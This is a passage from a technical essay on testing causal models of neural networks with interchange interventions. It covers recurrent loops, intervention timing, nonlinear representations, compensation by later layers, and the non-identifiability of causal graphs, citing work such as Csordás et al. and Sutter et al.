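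Swapping the entire state would be a much weaker test. A recurrent network carries only its state forward, so after a complete swap it must continue exactly as the source run would have if given the same brackets, whatever its mechanism.

*Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) applies this approach to trained recurrent networks. It tests whether a rotation splits the state into one part for a count, another for the phase of the task, and a remainder that matters for neither. The experimenters swap one part at a single time step and measure the share of trials in which the network then behaves correctly. The LSTM, one of the two network types, carries two state vectors from step to step, so they join these vectors before searching for directions.

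### How far the theory covers loops

The summary graph of the bracket model has a loop because the count influences its own later value. Unrolling the graph removes the loop, so swaps pose no special problem in the unrolled model. *Causal Abstraction*, by Geiger and colleagues, defines these swaps, called interchange interventions, only for acyclic models with inputs and outputs. A swap requires the value that a variable would have on the source input, and in a cyclic model that value may not be unique. For example, the equations x = tanh(2y) and y = tanh(2x) have three solutions. One could probably extend the definition to the simple SCMs of Bongers and colleagues, which always have exactly one solution.

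Their general definition of abstraction is broader and allows loops. It treats a causal model as a set of equations that may have one solution, several or none. For every pair of matching interventions, translating all the solutions of the detailed model must give exactly the solutions of the simpler model.

Their worked example is bubble sort, an algorithm that passes through a list again and again and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. The list 3, 2, 1 becomes 2, 1, 3 after one pass and 1, 2, 3 after two, and further passes change nothing. The detailed model has separate variables for every comparison and every pass, and no loops. They simplify it in three steps:

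1. They remove the comparisons within each pass, leaving only the list after each pass.
2. They merge all later copies of each list position into one variable, whose value is the position's whole history. For the first position of the example, this is 2, 1, 1, 1 and so on.
3. They replace each history by the value at which it settles, which is 1 for the first position.

Loops appear at step 2 because the histories of different positions have to fit together into a valid run of the algorithm. Step 3 turns these histories into an equilibrium, so the example moves from an unrolled graph to an equilibrium model within one theory. However, the example is an algorithm rather than a trained network, and it involves no swaps. After step 2, setting a variable means fixing a position's entire history, so an experiment that changes one position during a single pass no longer corresponds to setting any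 variable in the merged model.

### Changing a variable once or holding it fixed

The same restriction applies when someone tests an equilibrium model of a recurrent network. Take the two features from earlier sections, without any outside input:

x(t+1) = 0.5·y(t)

y(t+1) = 0.8·x(t)

Both start at 0. One experimenter sets x to 1 at step 0 and then leaves the network alone, while another holds x at 1 throughout.

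| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y if x is 1 only at step 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.13 |
| y if x stays at 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

In an equilibrium model, do(x = 1) holds x at 1 permanently. The model correctly predicts that y is then 0.8, but it can't represent a one-time change to x. A researcher who changed x once and measured y at step 4 would find no effect and might wrongly reject the model.

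Most activation swaps are one-time changes. Feucht and colleagues swapped activations at one layer of one token, and the bracket experiment changes the count at one step. To test an equilibrium model, the experimenter must set the same value at every step until the rest of the network settles. Holding the bracket network's count at 2 would prevent the network from ever indicating that all brackets are closed, whereas changing the count to 2 once lets the network continue counting from there.

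A one-time change can have a lasting effect. In the tanh network that stores one bit, moving both features from 0.96 to −0.96 for a single step changes the memory permanently. In the looped transformer Ouro, removing a concept in one repetition changed no answers, but removing it in every repetition changed many. Experimenters therefore need to report how long the intervention lasted and when they measured its effect.

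### When the information has no direction of its own

A failed swap can mean that the small model is wrong, or that the experimenter looked for its variables in the wrong form. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes a case of the second problem. The researchers trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), a common type of recurrent network, to read up to nine random symbols and then repeat them. Even the smallest networks, with 48 units, repeated 95% of the sequences without an error, so they must have stored every symbol.

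The natural hypothesis is that each position in the sequence has its own set of directions. To test it, Csordás and colleagues took the state at the end of the input, replaced its components along the directions for some positions with those from another sequence, and had the network generate its output from the altered state. They used a variant of DAS that also learned how many directions each position needs. The intervention worked in the largest networks but failed completely in the smallest, where searching for directions that store pairs of neighbouring symbols did not help either.

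The small networks store symbols at different magnitudes instead of in different directions. A GRU has gates that control how much of each new input enters its state. In these networks the gates close gradually over the sequence, so each symbol enters at a smaller magnitude than the one before. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the symbols lie in layers.

Decimal numbers work similarly. The number 3.72 stores three digits at different scales as one position on a line. Adding 0.1 × (4 − 7) = −0.3 changes the second digit from 7 to 4. Copying another number's position would replace all three digits, not just the second.

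The successful intervention on the small networks has the same form:

new state = old state + scale for the position × (vector for new symbol − vector for old symbol)

Training found the scales and the vectors, while the network itself stayed fixed.

| Units in the network | Swap of single symbols | Swap of symbol pairs | Change by scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
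| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The columns are not fully comparable. The single-symbol test swapped about half of the positions at once, whereas the pair test changed one symbol at a time. Changing a symbol by scale also requires the experimenter to know which symbol is already there, while a swap copies whatever the other run contains. But these differences can't explain scores of 0% and 1% in networks that solve the task. Network size can't explain them either, because DAS worked on equally small networks that did not receive their own previous output as input.

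The small model "one variable per position" was correct for all six network sizes, and only the assumption about directions failed. A researcher who tested only for directions would have rejected a correct model. Allowing other kinds of translation between activations and variables avoids this mistake, but translations that are too flexible make the test trivial. The largest networks passed both the test for directions and the test for scale, so passing one test does not rule out the other description.

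### What does a score of 70% mean?

If 70% of swaps succeed, the small model might be roughly right everywhere, or exactly right for some inputs and wrong for the rest. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) look for the second case in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* by using different small models for different inputs.

The language model GPT-2 small was trained to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, each between 1 and 10. The proposed causal models differ in what an inner variable contains: one of the numbers, the sum of two of them, or the complete sum. Up to layer 4, each number could be swapped separately. By layer 11, only the complete sum remained. In the layers between, the causal models' scores changed gradually, and no model with a single number or a pair was fully accurate. The model with X + Y did better than those with the other pairs, probably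 because the network has read X but not Z when it processes Y.

The model with the complete sum scored 100% at every layer, but this is no achievement. It claims only that the inputs affect the answer through the chosen directions, and 256 directions across all the tokens were enough for that. Pîslar and colleagues call it the trivial model. They measure a hypothesis by two numbers:

- faithfulness, which is the interchange intervention accuracy;
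- strength, which is the share of inputs that the hypothesis explains with a non-trivial model.

Assigning every input to the trivial model gives perfect faithfulness but no strength. To find better combinations, the search tests swaps between all pairs of inputs. For each small model, it then collects as many inputs as possible while keeping the average accuracy of swaps among them above a chosen level. It assigns the largest of these sets to its model and repeats the process with the remaining inputs.

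The gain from combining models was clearest in a second task, in which GPT-2 small evaluated logical expressions such as "not (X and not Y)". When Pîslar and colleagues required perfect faithfulness, single models explained at most about half of the 64 possible inputs, while one combination explained 75% and another 88%. When they required only 80% faithfulness, both single models and combinations covered every input.

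This is more informative than an average because it identifies the inputs for which a model works. But the search doesn't explain why the network would treat those inputs differently. It also scores only swaps between inputs in the same group, so it doesn't show what happens when the source and base belong to different groups. Without a rule for the groups, a combination could be a set of unrelated exceptions. A rule such as "the network adds X and Y first when X is small" would be a further testable hypothesis.

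The method covers only models without loops. A recurrent network might also need different small models at different time steps, because its circuits can reorganise during a task.

### Later layers can compensate

Tests by intervention assume that the rest of the network responds to a change in the way the small model predicts. As an earlier section described, McGrath and colleagues found that disabling one attention layer can lead a later one to contribute more. They capture the problem in a small causal model with an input u, an internal variable x = u, and an output

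y = x + f

where f is 0 if x equals u, and u otherwise. With u = 1, the intact network has x = 1, f = 0 and y = 1. If an experimenter sets x to 0, f becomes 1 and y is still 1. The total effect of x on y is zero, although x alone supplied the output before the intervention. If the experimenter also holds f at 0, y falls to 0, which reveals the direct effect.

In one 7-billion-parameter language model, disabling attention layers in the middle of the network lowered the score of the model's preferred next token, but changes in later layers made up for about 70% of the loss. So if a layer contributed 3 points to that score, disabling it might lower the score by only 0.9 points.

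This recovery occurred because other attention layers contributed more and late feedforward layers, which normally lower the score of the preferred token, lowered it less. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, cannot be the reason, because the model was trained without it. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself might occasionally break a component and so favor networks that can compensate, but they did not test this.

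A correct causal model can fail an intervention test if the network compensates for the change. Later layers that still have access to the base input may partly undo a swap, and the experimenter may conclude that the swapped part does not matter. When Feucht and colleagues pushed Llama's addition features towards a different sum, they had to scale the features to ten times their normal size. They suggest that these features alone may not fully override the later computation.

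Experimenters can separate an intervention's direct effect from the later layers' compensation by measuring the output twice, once with those layers free to respond and once with them held at their original values. If the results differ, the small model needs a variable for the compensating part. In a recurrent network, the compensation can come at a later step, as when y restores x in the tanh network after an experimenter sets x to 0 for one step.

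### Swaps can create unnatural states

Setting an activation to zero or adding a large vector can give it a value it never has on any real input. Swaps partly avoid this because the new value comes from an actual run. For alignments based on swaps, *Causal Abstraction*, by Geiger and colleagues, defines the translation into the small model only for values that some input produces.

But the swapped part and the rest of the state may never occur together. The tanh network with half-size updates rests with both features at 0.96 or both at −0.96. Copying only x from a low run into a high run gives x = −0.96 and y = 0.96. If x stored the bit, the network should become low, and if y stored it, the network should stay high. Instead, both features move to 0 at the next step. This is the unstable equilibrium between the two memories, so a small disturbance then determines where the network ends up.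 The experiment shows how the network responds to a conflict between x and y that doesn't occur in normal use. Copying x and y together transfers the memory.

A partial swap in a large network could create similar contradictions that are much harder to notice. In the bracket example, the experimenter can check for them directly. The swap is supposed to produce a state with the letter A and a count of 2, and the network also reaches such a state by itself when it reads A and two opening brackets. The experimenter can measure how far apart the two states are and whether the network continues in the same way from both. If the swapped state is far from every state the network reaches on real inputs, the test gives only weak evidence about the small model, whether its prediction is right or wrong.

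## How many different causal models fit the same activations?

Even if a small causal model passes every test in the previous section, other models can pass them too, and often there are infinitely many. Some of these models match the recordings but predict different results for some interventions, so an experiment can distinguish them. No experiment on the network can distinguish models that predict the same result for every intervention and differ only in which quantities they use as variables.

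### A loop that depends on the time step

Take the two features from earlier sections, with fresh, independent noise of variance 1 at every step:

x(t+1) = 0.5·y(t) + noise

y(t+1) = 0.8·x(t) + noise

As an earlier section showed, recording every second step hides this loop. The table gives the coefficients a researcher would estimate at several recording intervals.

| Steps between recordings | x on x | y on x | x on y | y on y |
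|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |

The loop shows up in the recordings only when the interval between them is an odd number of steps. At an interval of two steps, the noise doesn't reveal the loop either. x collects its own latest noise and the previous step's noise in y, while y collects its own latest noise and the previous step's noise in x. These are four separate random numbers, so the recordings look exactly like recordings of two unrelated features.

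Suppose that the noise is normally distributed and the researcher doesn't know its variance. Then at least three kinds of one-step model fit the two-step recordings perfectly:

- x and y raise each other, with coefficients of 0.5 and 0.8;
- x and y lower each other, with coefficients of −0.5 and −0.8;
- each feature affects only itself, with a coefficient of 0.63 (and noise variances of 0.89 and 1.17).

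Loops of other strengths, such as 0.4 and 1, also fit. More recordings at the same interval would not help.

An experimenter can distinguish the three models by holding x fixed for the whole interval. Changing x for only one step is not enough, as before. When x is held at 1 rather than 0, y is 0.8 higher in the first model, 0.8 lower in the second, and unchanged in the third.

### A loop that depends on the variables

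Even a researcher who records every step can make the loop disappear by describing the same state with two different numbers:

p = x + 0.79·y

q = x − 0.79·y

Substituting these into the equations gives

p(t+1) = 0.63·p(t) + noise

q(t+1) = −0.63·q(t) + noise

Now neither variable influences the other. p and q are the system's eigenvector coordinates, so each update only multiplies each one by its own constant. The change of variables loses no information, since x = (p + q)/2 and y = 0.63·(p − q).

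The two descriptions also predict the same results for every experiment. For example, raising x by 1 raises both p and q by 1. At the next step p is higher by 0.63 and q is lower by 0.63, so x is back to normal and y is higher by 0.8. The original equations give the same answer.

One might prefer x and y because their noise terms are independent, whereas those of p and q have a correlation of 0.23. But this isn't decisive. Consider a third pair, u = 0.62·x + 0.78·y and v = 0.78·x − 0.62·y, for which

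u(t+1) = 0.63·u(t) + 0.30·v(t) + noise

v(t+1) = −0.63·v(t) + noise

If the original noise is normally distributed, the noise terms of u and v are independent too.

| Variables | Links between them | Noise terms |
|---|---|---|
| x and y | Both directions | Independent |
| p and q | None | Correlated |
| u and v | From v to u | Independent if normally distributed |

If the noise were non-Gaussian, the noise terms of u and v would be uncorrelated but not independent, and the recordings would be evidence for x and y over u and v. Song and colleagues used this principle. It requires real, independent noise, which a network's activations often lack.

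Some loops remain under every linear change of variables. If y(t+1) = −0.8·x(t), then x lowers y while y raises x, the eigenvalues are imaginary, and the state rotates. A linear model without a loop between distinct variables always has real eigenvalues, so no pair of real coordinates can remove this loop. Recording only every second step would still hide it.

*Identifying Connectivity Distributions from Neural Dynamics Using Flows* (Kim, Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for low-rank recurrent networks, in which a few underlying variables summarise the activity of all the units. If the input varies suitably over time, the activity determines these variables only up to an invertible linear transformation. The change from x and y to p and q is one such transformation.

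### What could justify a choice?

Whether a causal model contains a loop therefore depends on its variables and its time step. In a recurrent network, one update is a natural time step because the network computes each new value from the old ones over that interval. A longer step can still be useful to someone who intervenes and measures only over longer periods.

The network's nonlinear functions can give a reason to choose one set of variables over another. In the earlier network with x = tanh(2y) and y = tanh(2x), the sum and difference of the features are almost uncoupled near 0, like p and q, but not further away. For example, if the sum is 0.5, the next sum is 0.92 when the difference is 0 but 0.44 when the difference is 1. The original variables give simpler equations, each with a single cause, because the network applies tanh to each of them separately.

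The coordinates of a transformer's residual stream have no special status, so they give less guidance on which variables to choose. A researcher could look at which directions later layers read, or choose variables for a practical purpose. Someone who wants to make a language model less angry needs a variable for anger, even if a mixture of anger and guilt would give a simpler graph. That is a good reason to draw the graph with an anger variable, but a loop in it might not appear in graphs that use other variables.

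### Errors that more data can't fix

So far the fitted equations have had the right form. In *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks*, Das and Fiete (2020) studied what happens when the form is wrong. They simulated neurons on a ring, all with the same pattern of connections to their neighbours. A single parameter scaled every recurrent connection, so they could strengthen the feedback without changing which neurons were connected. Medical Xpress' *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits* (2020) describes three regimes: weak feedback, as in a sensory circuit; medium feedback, which amplifies the input; and strong feedback, which can support memory.

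Das and Fiete found that with strong feedback, the network produced its own patterns of activity, and neurons without a direct connection became highly correlated. Algorithms then wrongly inferred connections between them. Even sophisticated methods with unlimited data from every cell showed this bias, so hidden common causes did not explain it. The errors arose because the model used for inference differed from the true dynamics, a mismatch Das and Fiete consider inevitable for real systems.

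A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that h is 0, 1 or 2, and that it drives two features that have no influence on each other:

x(t+1) = h(t)² + noise

y(t+1) = h(t)² + noise

The noise in x has variance 0.1. A researcher records all three variables but predicts y from a weighted sum of h and x. If h keeps its value throughout each run, as in a network that stores a memory, x contains information about h² that a linear term in h can't express.

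| Behaviour of h | Fitted model | Coefficient of h or h² | Coefficient of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant within a run | Linear in h and x | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Constant within a run | Linear in h² and x | 1 | 0 |
| New random value at each step | Linear in h and x | 2 | 0 |

The false arrow from x to y in the first row disappears if the researcher uses the correct equation. It also disappears if h keeps changing, even with the wrong equation, because x then reflects an older value of h.

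Das and Fiete propose a similar remedy. They suppress the network's activity with a simple perturbation and analyse what happens while it is still far from equilibrium, before the usual correlations return. Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020) points out that this doesn't require a separate, precisely controlled perturbation for every neuron. The method would be easy to try on a recurrent network running on a computer. Applying it to a language model is less straightforward, because suppressing many features at once may produce text unlike anything the model normally writes.

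Later work supports the concern about strong connections. *Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning* finds that errors caused by slowly varying unobserved activity are worse when the coupling is stronger. But better methods can reduce the problem. In *Self-Supervised Discovery of Neural Circuits in Spatially Patterned Neural Responses* (2025), a graph neural network with extra nodes for unobserved neurons recovered the connections of simulated ring networks more accurately than standard methods. The connections it inferred from mouse recordings agreed with theory, but this is weaker evidence because the true connections were unknown.

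### Feedback or external input?

A network's activity may also not be enough to determine whether the network has any feedback at all. *Interplay between external inputs and recurrent dynamics during movement preparation and execution* fits a model of motor cortex to neural recordings and lets both the connections and the external inputs vary. The reconstruction error is essentially the same over a wide range of solutions, from one with no recurrent connections, where the inputs produce all of the dynamics, to one with strong recurrent connections.

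In a language model, the text can drive two features one after the other. This is a reason to measure the input rather than fit it.

A well-chosen statistic can also help distinguish between models that otherwise fit the same activity. *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity* compares a strongly recurrent model with a weakly recurrent one, using three statistics of how neurons vary individually and together. With stronger external noise, the weakly recurrent model matched the other on two of the statistics, so those two alone would not have distinguished the models. The third still differed greatly, and only the strongly recurrent model reproduced the value from the experiment.

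Kim and colleagues found another source of ambiguity in low-rank networks. Units that respond identically to the underlying variables and inputs always have the same activity, so only the average of their outgoing weights matters. Giving each of 1,000 such units a weight of 1 has the same effect as giving half of them a weight of 2 and the rest 0. Their method chooses the most random (maximum-entropy) distribution of weights that is compatible with the dynamics and some added constraints. This yields a unique answer, but one that depends partly on the researcher's choices, such as the spread of the outgoing weights, which the recordings don't determine. Kim and colleagues suggest that interventions or biological constraints might determine it.

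### Three explanations of a network with two hidden units

Interchange intervention tests have the same ambiguity. For example, a network can compute "p and q" with two hidden units, one that copies p and one that copies q, with 1 for true and 0 for false. It answers "true" if the two units sum to more than 1.5. The obvious causal model has one variable for p, one for q, and an answer that is true if both are true.

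Let e be true if p and q are equal. The pair p and e also determines the state of the network. For instance, if p is true and e is false, q must be false. The answer is true exactly when p and e are both true. An experimenter can therefore translate the hidden state into p and e, replace e with its value on another input, and translate the result back. The network will always give the answer that this second causal model predicts. The pair q and e works equally well.

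| Variables | Answer | Swaps with the predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| p and q | p and q | 100% |
| p and e | p and e | 100% |
| q and e | q and e | 100% |

These are the only ways to describe the four hidden states with two true-or-false variables, apart from renaming or negating them. They give different causal graphs, because e depends on both inputs while p and q each depend on one. If the experimenter may only rotate the two units, as in DAS, the models with e fail. Which of the three explanations fit therefore depends on the translations the experimenter allows.

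*Everything, everywhere, all at once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) found that several algorithms can be causally aligned with one network, and that one algorithm can align with different parts of the same network, according to a summary in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025). A researcher who has found the right algorithm may therefore still have the wrong location for it.

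### Can any algorithm fit any network?

Sutter and colleagues took this ambiguity to its limit. They proved that, if the translation between activations and variables can be any invertible function in each layer, every algorithm is a causal abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

- the possible inputs form a countable set, as texts do;
- different inputs always produce different activations in every layer;
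- every layer has states that lead to each possible answer;
- the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer;
- the network solves the task.

The proof works because a flexible enough translation can run the algorithm itself. Every layer still contains all the information about the input, so the translation can calculate each of the algorithm's variables, give it its own coordinate, and keep the other information in the remaining coordinates. After a swap, the translation turns the new combination of values into a state from which the later layers produce the required answer. The third condition guarantees that such a state exists.

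The conditions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring numerical rounding, transformers with random weights almost always meet the second condition. They acknowledge that the third can fail in theory but consider it realistic in practice.

The theorem covers only algorithms without loops, and the paper leaves loops to future work. But unrolling a loop produces an algorithm without loops, so the theorem can still apply to an unrolled model. It allows a different translation for each layer, but a recurrent network applies the same weights at every step, so one can add the restriction that the translation also be the same at every step.

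#### Experiments on untrained networks

An existence proof doesn't show that anyone could find such a translation, so Sutter and colleagues trained some. They compared three kinds:

- sets of individual neurons;
- linear translations, as in DAS;
- nonlinear translations by a reversible neural network, which they could make larger or smaller.

Their first task, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues had also used, was to decide whether two pairs of objects have the same relation. The scores for the variables "the left pair matches" and "both pairs' relations" dropped substantially in the third layer with linear translations, but were almost perfect in every layer with nonlinear ones. The choice of translation therefore affects which layers appear to contain the variables, and a researcher who used linear translations might conclude that only the early layers do.

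The most flexible translations also scored over 80% on networks with random weights. The one exception among the hypotheses was the model that stores the first object, which stayed near 50% with all three kinds of translation. Further experiments suggested that the translating network was too small to use the available information, so this failure doesn't contradict the theorem.

The second task used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. A model reads "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the two largest of the four models learned the task, but nonlinear translations aligned the algorithm with all four. The score was 100% on untrained models of every size.

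The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it does not cover these results. The results also show a weakness in the score. If an experimenter swaps in a value from the same input, an invertible translation leaves the state unchanged, and an untrained network still gives its usual wrong answer. The network succeeds only when the swap changes the state, because the translation can then produce a state that leads to the right answer.

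### Three ways to limit the translations

#### Allow only simple ones

The easiest reply is to go back to linear translations, which rule out the theorem's construction. Some evidence supports this choice. As the largest Pythia model learned the task, linear translations' scores rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy, while an eight-layer nonlinear translation scored almost perfectly throughout training. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't justify the intuition formally. Linear translations sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so they may also learn part of the task.

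Even linear swaps are disputed. According to Sutter and colleagues, Makelov and colleagues (2024) found cases in which changing a direction affected the output by activating a parallel pathway rather than by controlling the intended feature. Wu and colleagues (2024) replied that such illusions may come from how the method is evaluated, and that they depend on how causation is defined.

Banning nonlinear translations would also rule out correct models, such as the one for the small recurrent networks of Csordás and colleagues. It seems better to allow a specific nonlinear form when there is a reason for it, such as gates that close gradually, than to use a large network to find any form that works. Sutter and colleagues likewise recommend deciding case by case, and weighing accuracy against complexity when there is no good reason to assume linearity.

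Researchers faced the same problem with probes, small models trained to read a concept from activations, because a complex probe can memorise the answers. According to Sutter and colleagues, proposed solutions included measuring how much a probe can memorise and reporting accuracy for several levels of complexity, but researchers never settled the debate.

#### Test on inputs that are new in the right way

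The translation in the proof amounts to extreme overfitting, because it uses complete knowledge of the network and its inputs. The translations learned in the main experiments still often worked on held-out test data, but scores were low on the Pythia task when Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing.

The proposed algorithm depends on the order of the names, not on which names they are, so a translation that finds the algorithm's variable should also work for new names. Holding out random sentences is a weaker test if the same names appear in the training and test sets. For a recurrent network that counts brackets, one could train the translation on short sequences and test it on longer ones whose counts also appeared in training.

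#### Compare with a network that learned nothing

If a method scores 100% on a network with random weights, the same score on a trained network is not evidence that training produced the algorithm. The relevant measure is the difference between the two scores when the architecture, the translation and the amount of training data are the same.

If the translation works better on a trained network than on a random one, it depends on something training produced. This doesn't show that this particular network uses the proposed algorithm, because two trained networks can solve the same task in different ways. A random network can also contain useful structure. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) examined 3,400 recurrent networks trained on four tasks, including storing bits and producing sine waves, and found that networks with similar performance could have very different internal solutions.

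### Narrowing the set

#### Joint interventions that played no part in the fitting

Intervening on one feature at a time can fail to distinguish between different causal models. Suppose features x1 and x2 and an output y are all normally on. In one model, y is on if at least one of the two features is on. In another, neither feature affects y. Turning off either feature alone leaves y on in both models.

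| Intervention | y if one feature is enough | y if neither matters |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off x1 | On | On |
| Switch off x2 | On | On |
| Switch off both | Off | On |

Only the joint intervention separates the models. A graph with 12 features has 66 pairs, so a researcher could fit the model to interventions on single features and then predict the results for all the pairs. The researcher should compare these predictions with a simple baseline, such as the sum of the two separate effects. If the causal model does no better than the baseline, the results do not yet support the extra structure in its graph. In a network with feedback, the researcher should also vary how long the interventions last.

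#### Networks with known mechanisms

If a method can't recover a mechanism that someone built into a network, there is little reason to trust it to find an unknown one. Das and Fiete's design is a good model for testing methods on known mechanisms, because they varied the strength of the feedback while keeping the connections fixed. A method that works with weak feedback may fail with strong feedback, so it needs to be tested at more than one strength.

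*CORNN* (2023) presents a fast way to fit recurrent networks to recordings. In simulations, the method reproduced the dynamics and the underlying attractors (the states or paths at which a network settles), even when the recordings covered few of the neurons and the fitted model differed from the true one. This is encouraging, and it is compatible with Das and Fiete's result because different connections can produce the same attractors. A fit that recovers the attractors can therefore still be wrong about which unit influences which.

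#### Agreement across choices of features

Someone who fits a graph to SAE features can train several SAEs with different random seeds and dictionary sizes, then fit a graph to each. Comparing the arrows directly would be too strict, because the graph of x and y and the graph of p and q describe the same system, but only the first has a loop.

In their simulations, Kim and colleagues deal with this by finding the linear transformation that best matches the fitted variables to the true ones before comparing the connections. A researcher could similarly translate one SAE's features into another's as far as possible. Another option is to compare predictions for the same physical experiment, such as adding a given vector to the activations at a given layer and token. The model of x and y and the model of p and q would then make identical predictions. If two graphs still make different predictions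 after this translation, at least one is wrong, and running the experiment can show which.
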